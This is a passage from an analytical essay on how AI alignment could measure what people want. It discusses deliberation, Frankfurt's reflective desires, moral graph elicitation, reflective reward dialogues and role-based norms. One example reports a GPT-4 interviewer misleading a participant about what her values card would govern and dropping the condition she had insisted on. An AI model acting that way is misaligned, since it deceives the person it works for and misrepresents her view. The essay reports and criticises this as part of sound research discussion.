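An agent's change of position also doesn't by itself change the view of the person it represents. Participants did revise their own budgets after using an agent, by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 after joining the discussion. But the agents negotiated using what people had said in an interview beforehand, so the resulting policy is a compromise between those earlier views. Nobody knows whether the people would have accepted the arguments that their agents accepted.

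### Discussion as a standard or as more evidence

The case for treating discussion as the standard is strongest when people need a common rule, for example about how a chatbot should advise someone who owes a friend an apology. Habermas thinks a fair rule is one that everyone affected could accept in free discussion. If he is right, people work out the correct answer by discussing it, rather than uncovering one already in their heads, and nobody else has the authority to work it out for them.

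Revel and Pénigaud accept that people's views form in this way but draw a more cautious conclusion. They argue that there is no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it, and that different procedures can give different but equally reasonable accounts of what a public wants. They recommend using these accounts to help people find common ground, and warn against treating them as binding decisions. They also point out that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it had discussed the issue, while people who didn't take part still hold their old views.

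On this second view, an opinion recorded after a discussion is one more expressed preference. It may deserve more weight than an earlier one, but a developer has to say why. The fact that people discussed the issue is not enough if the mediator was biased or the most stubborn speaker won. If people learned that the earlier figures were wrong, that is a good reason, though then it is the facts that show that the first opinion was mistaken.

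A developer can treat the results of discussion as evidence at first and give them more authority as they prove stable. If several groups with different mediators and starting majorities all concluded that a chatbot should mention understated costs even when the user hopes for praise, the developer would have good grounds for adopting that as a general rule. If the conclusion changed with the mediator, it would reflect the mediators' influence more than the public's views.

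Even a stable result would leave private tastes unchanged. The user who wanted encouragement before meeting the bank could help write the rule about costs, agree with it completely, and still enjoy the flattering reply more. Because the rule is about how the chatbot should treat everyone and the rating records what one person liked that evening, neither shows that the other is distorted.

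## What people endorse on reflection: moral graphs and reflective dialogue

The user who enjoys flattery can also ask whether they want to be someone who enjoys it. If they don't want to be, they have found fault with their own preference without a critic's help. A preference that survives this examination is a reflective preference. Judging by reflective preferences leaves more authority with the person than judging by an idealised self or a group discussion, so this standard should appeal to anyone who shares Habermas's worry about critics.

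### The addict who does not want to want the drug

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such judgements in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He was most interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to be the one they act on.

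Frankfurt describes three addicts, all of whom crave the drug and take it. The unwilling addict also wants to stay off it, and wants to act on that desire instead. The willing addict is happy to have the craving. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling addict but doesn't care which one he acts on.

A record of what they took would look the same for all three addicts, but only the unwilling addict can complain that a force other than his own made him take the drug. According to Frankfurt, by wanting one desire to prevail, this addict identifies with it and treats the craving as something outside himself. The higher-order desire seems to have authority because it shows which of the conflicting desires the person sides with.

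Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Adding it to the addict's conflict doesn't explain why it should decide the matter. If it needs support from a third-order desire, that desire will need support too, and stopping at the second level looks arbitrary.

Frankfurt later compared the addict to someone checking a sum. A person who gets the same answer twice could keep checking forever, but can reasonably stop because there is no reason to expect a different result. An addict who has thought the matter through and has no doubts left can stop too. This answers the worry about an endless series well. But a sum has a correct answer whatever anyone thinks, and it is less clear what the addict is checking his desire against.

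Watson himself thinks authority comes from what a person judges to be worthwhile. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in doing this, not even a good that other considerations outweigh.

Watson distinguishes valuing something from merely desiring it by where the want comes from. Someone may want to eat because they are hungry, because they enjoy eating, or because they want to be well nourished, and in each case they want the same thing. Likewise, somebody has to ask a chatbot user to find out whether they value encouragement or just crave praise.

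The answer may still not settle the question. Watson also imagines a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason at all to act on them. Many people would say that his values, not his desires, have gone wrong.

### Interviewing people about their values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, turned questions of this kind into a method called moral graph elicitation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion shows what they care about.

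The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans, a sample that matched the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT:

- A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
- A parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer.
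- Someone asks for a description of the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. Many people began with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asked them about a time when they had lived by this value, a person they admired for it, and what they or that person had paid attention to.

The chatbot used the answers to write a values card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to attend to. The list matters more than the title, because people who all say they value honesty might attend to different things, such as the limits of their evidence, how the listener could misunderstand them, or whether the words feel true to who they are. Participants could ask for changes to their card, and 97% of them ended up with a card. The software then merged cards that seemed to express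 the same value. The whole process typically took 15 minutes.

### Which value is wiser

To connect the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given situation if someone who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second, because the first makes clear what was important about the second or balances it with other concerns.

GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who had moved from one value to another. Each participant read three of the stories and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers built the moral graph by linking the old value to the new one wherever a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, and they labelled each link with the situation in which it applied.

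Three of the values for the parenting question were inspiring discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Participants agreed that when motivation is the problem, a person who moves from discipline to curiosity has become wiser. Both values are meant to produce a sense of achievement, and curiosity does so more effectively. Participants did not rank curiosity against family, because someone who switches between those two has started to care about something else.

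The researchers chose the winning values with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. A value scores well if links lead to it, and better if those links come from high-scoring values. The table shows how PageRank, with its usual settings, would score these three values if they were the whole graph. The last column adds a hypothetical second link, as if participants had also judged family wiser than curiosity.

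| Value | Discipline → curiosity | Discipline → curiosity → family |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 26% | 18% |
| Curiosity | 48% | 34% |
| Family | 26% | 47% |

With the single link, the curiosity card wins. A chatbot answering the parent would identify motivation as the issue, look up that card and favour replies that fit its list, which includes noticing when someone's eyes light up with interest. It might suggest that the parent find out what the boy is doing on the computer before taking it away.

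The second link moves family above discipline as well as curiosity, although nobody compared family with discipline. The method assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over in this way. Klingefjord and colleagues say this seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

In the middle column, family scores no better than discipline because no link leads to it. A developer who looked only at the scores would rank curiosity above family, although participants saw neither as better. Klingefjord and colleagues say that where people can't reconcile two values, the graph should make no recommendation and leave the model some discretion. A developer would therefore need to keep the links as well as the ranking.

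PageRank can also identify values that a simple vote would miss. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. But this is only one value, and having faced a decision is a rough guide to being wise about it.

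### What the participants endorsed

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values.

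Revel and Pénigaud set two tests for a picture of public opinion. People should recognise themselves in it, and it should come from people who have weighed their aims against conflicting ones. The two figures near 89% are mostly evidence of recognition. An appendix to the moral graph paper cites the second figure as the share of people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The figure doesn't show this, because it comes from a question about fairness, and people can think a result is fair while still preferring their own value.

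The graph contained only one small loop, in which participants judged each value wiser than the one before it and the first wiser than the last. This suggests their judgements were fairly consistent. But with 100 links among 85 values, participants never linked most pairs, so they had few chances to contradict one another.

In Frankfurt's account, the addict's judgement has authority because it concerns his own desires. The graph's links, unlike the interviews, record what a majority thought about a fictional person's change of values. A parent who still believes in discipline after reading the story has reflected and kept their view, but the majority's judgement prevails in the graph. Following the majority could be a sensible way to decide how one chatbot should answer many parents, but it doesn't show what this parent wants on reflection.

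In this study, Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, so they could not say whether people would like the answers of a chatbot that followed it.

### Talking before rating

A system can avoid majority voting by learning a separate reward for each person. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built such a system, in which a language model talks with the user before trying to predict their ratings. They reason that people facing an unfamiliar question often have to construct a preference, so a developer should help them do it carefully.

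In the first study, 21 people at a Canadian university watched simulated agents gathering apples and rubbish on a small grid and judged whether one of them behaved respectfully. The dialogue had four steps.

1. The user looks at a few varied examples and explains what is or isn't respectful about each.
2. The language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider. The user says which of them matter and why, and can go back and revise the first answers.
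3. The model picks the example it is least sure about and asks the user to judge that one too.
4. The model rereads the whole conversation whenever it has to judge a new example. It now serves as the user's personal reward model.

The second study used the same procedure with nine people and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. Afterwards, participants in both studies labelled 50 new cases, and the researchers tested how well each method predicted labels it had not been given.

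| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with the user's explanations but no reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels from the same person | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels from every person | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score about 50% in either study. Reflection raised scores by 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second. The second study had so few participants that its margin of error ranged from 4 to 27 points.

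Conversations had mixed results compared with ordinary labels. For respect, a conversation about four examples was more useful than 30 labels. People disagreed so much about what respect meant that a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. For the car, where people agreed more, 30 labels beat a conversation about six examples by 14 points. Reflection therefore seems most useful when people's standards differ and labels are scarce.

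Even the 9 points are hard to interpret, because participants gave the test labels after the dialogue, in which the model had suggested features to consider. In interviews, several said the suggestions had changed their definition of respect. The system may have predicted their labels better because it had learned their standard, or because they had adopted some of its suggestions. Blair and colleagues could separate the two explanations by collecting labels from some people before the dialogue, or from people who had no dialogue.

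Only seven of the 21 people revised their first answers, and only one of the nine did. For many participants, the conversation probably helped more with explaining a view than with changing it. That is useful to a developer, but a weaker result than discovering what people want on reflection.

### Steering by the interviewer

Moral graph elicitation gives the interviewer even more influence, because the same language model conducts the interview and writes both the card and the stories. One participant first wrote that an abortion would be murder. After several questions, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed as long as the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own.

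The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, and asked her to think only about her own. She repeated that she agreed "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The conversation did uncover personal experience behind a slogan, which is why Klingefjord and colleagues present it as a success. But they designed the graph to guide answers to other people, so the chatbot misled her about what she was approving, and the card left out the condition she had insisted on.

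The stories are persuasive too. In the one about discipline, the narrator sticks to routines and ends up exhausted and uninspired, then talks to a friend about astronomy and happily spends hours reading about it. Most readers would probably agree that this person has learned something. They might say the same about a narrator who drifts between enthusiasms without finishing anything, then discovers that regular practice is satisfying.

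Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the method is open to bias from the model and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could easily measure this by showing half of the participants the story in which the narrator moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally well-written story in which the narrator moves from curiosity to discipline. If majorities in both groups said the narrator had become wiser, the link in the moral graph would reflect how the stories were written.

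A defender can correctly reply that every interviewer influences people, and that a two-button rating form does too, because it leaves no room for reasons. Participants in both studies could also at least disagree with the model. But these points only justify choosing an interview over a form. Developers should still run the same interview with different models and report which conclusions stay the same.

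### Starting points, excuses and second thoughts

Even a neutral interviewer could lead the same person to different conclusions by starting from different examples. In Blair and colleagues' study, participants often broadened their idea of respect after seeing a case that challenged it, so other cases might have broadened it differently. Researchers can test this by varying the examples at random and checking whether later judgements differ.

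If they do, a defender can still reply that a person might reasonably settle on either of two views, just as informed versions of one person may recommend different lives. The developer could then rely on what the person endorses from every starting point and ask again about the rest.

Rationalisation is harder to deal with, because it can look exactly like reflection. The philosophy paper *It's Easy Being Free* points out that an unwilling addict can end his inner conflict either by ceasing to want the drug or by ceasing to mind that he wants it. Similarly, a user who notices how much they like praise may decide that praise is good for their motivation. The paper adds that the second change may be more rational, since higher-order desires (desires about what to want) tend to respond better to reasons. Someone who feels guilty about every slice of cake, for example, may do well to drop the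 guilt.

Researchers can at least measure how readily people invent reasons. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. People usually missed the swap and explained a choice they hadn't made. A developer could do the same with two chatbot replies. If users defended the reply they had rejected as fluently as the one they had picked, their explanations would be poor evidence of why they chose as they did. The result would apply to users in general and wouldn't identify which of a particular user's reasons were sincere.

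People may also never reach a stable view by reflecting. Neither study can rule this out, because participants took part only once, and Blair and colleagues allowed only one round of revision to save time. Repeating the interviews after a week and after six months would show how many people still accepted their own card. A defender could reply, following Frankfurt, that a view doesn't have to be final, and that people may act on it as long as they have no particular reason to reopen the question. A developer who accepts this can give users an easy way to change their answer.

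None of these tests would settle whether a person's reflective view deserves authority. The man who blames the devil for his desires might give the same answer to every interviewer, in every order, for the rest of his life. That stability wouldn't show whether his beliefs about the devil are true, so an outsider who thinks he is mistaken has to dispute those beliefs directly.

### Agreeing on a role instead

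Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI alignment stop targeting preferences, even those people endorse on reflection. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and everyone with a stake in its behavior should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

Accountants work this way. Their profession requires accurate figures, so they don't have to find out whether a client secretly wants them. A chatbot acting as a business adviser should likewise point out when a plan understates its costs, because clients, their employees and the banks that lend to them all have reason to want advisers who do that. The developer can reject a flattering reply as bad advice without calling the user's liking for flattery distorted.

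This removes several difficulties with preferences. The standard for advisers does not change with a user's mood, and it can take account of people who never rate a reply. Different systems can also follow different norms, so nobody has to combine everyone's wishes into one score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still let developers learn rewards from people for narrow tasks where those people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

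*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital. Nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for them, and doctors on diagnosis and treatment. Averaging their preferences would hide this difference. But both professions accept principles such as respecting a patient's autonomy, and those principles could guide a system that works with either.

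Somebody still has to decide which role a system has. The user who wants encouragement before meeting the bank may be treating the chatbot as a friend, and a good friend might wait until tomorrow to bring up the costs. A general chatbot can be an adviser, a friend and a tutor within ten minutes. If the user chooses the role, the system is again guided by the user's preferences, but if the developer chooses it, the developer needs a reason that the user could accept.

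The negotiations may also be unfair. Li warns that participatory methods burden the people whose values they are supposed to include, and that the result may depend on whether a community has the means to organise the discussions. A group without the time or money for them could end up with norms that other people wrote.

A profession can agree on a bad norm. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of the doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. A medical chatbot that followed the standards of its role at the time would have withheld the diagnosis too. Many patients wanted to know, which was a good reason to change the norm. So what patients want can be grounds for criticising a role, as well as something the role has to serve.

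In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include the creators of the moral graph, try to combine agreed norms with the kind of values that moral graphs collect. They argue that idealised preferences rely on outside standards anyway, and would rather state openly what can count as a value. Love, responsibility and community would qualify, but tastes, passing fads and addictions would not. People would remain free to choose among the values that qualify.

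They also want such models to distinguish value changes that a person would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

Stating the standard openly is an improvement because people can then dispute it. But the line between a value and a taste may depend on how someone describes the preference. A user could explain the same rating by saying "I like warm replies," which sounds like a taste, or "People need courage before they do something difficult," which sounds like a value. An interviewer who heard the first explanation would put the preference on a card only if they asked another question.

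Even with agreed norms, a chatbot still has to learn what individuals want. The adviser's role requires honesty about the costs of the business plan, but it doesn't determine whether the user should borrow more to expand or keep the business small and have their evenings free. To give useful advice on that, the chatbot has to find out which the user wants, and its evidence will again be what the user says and does.
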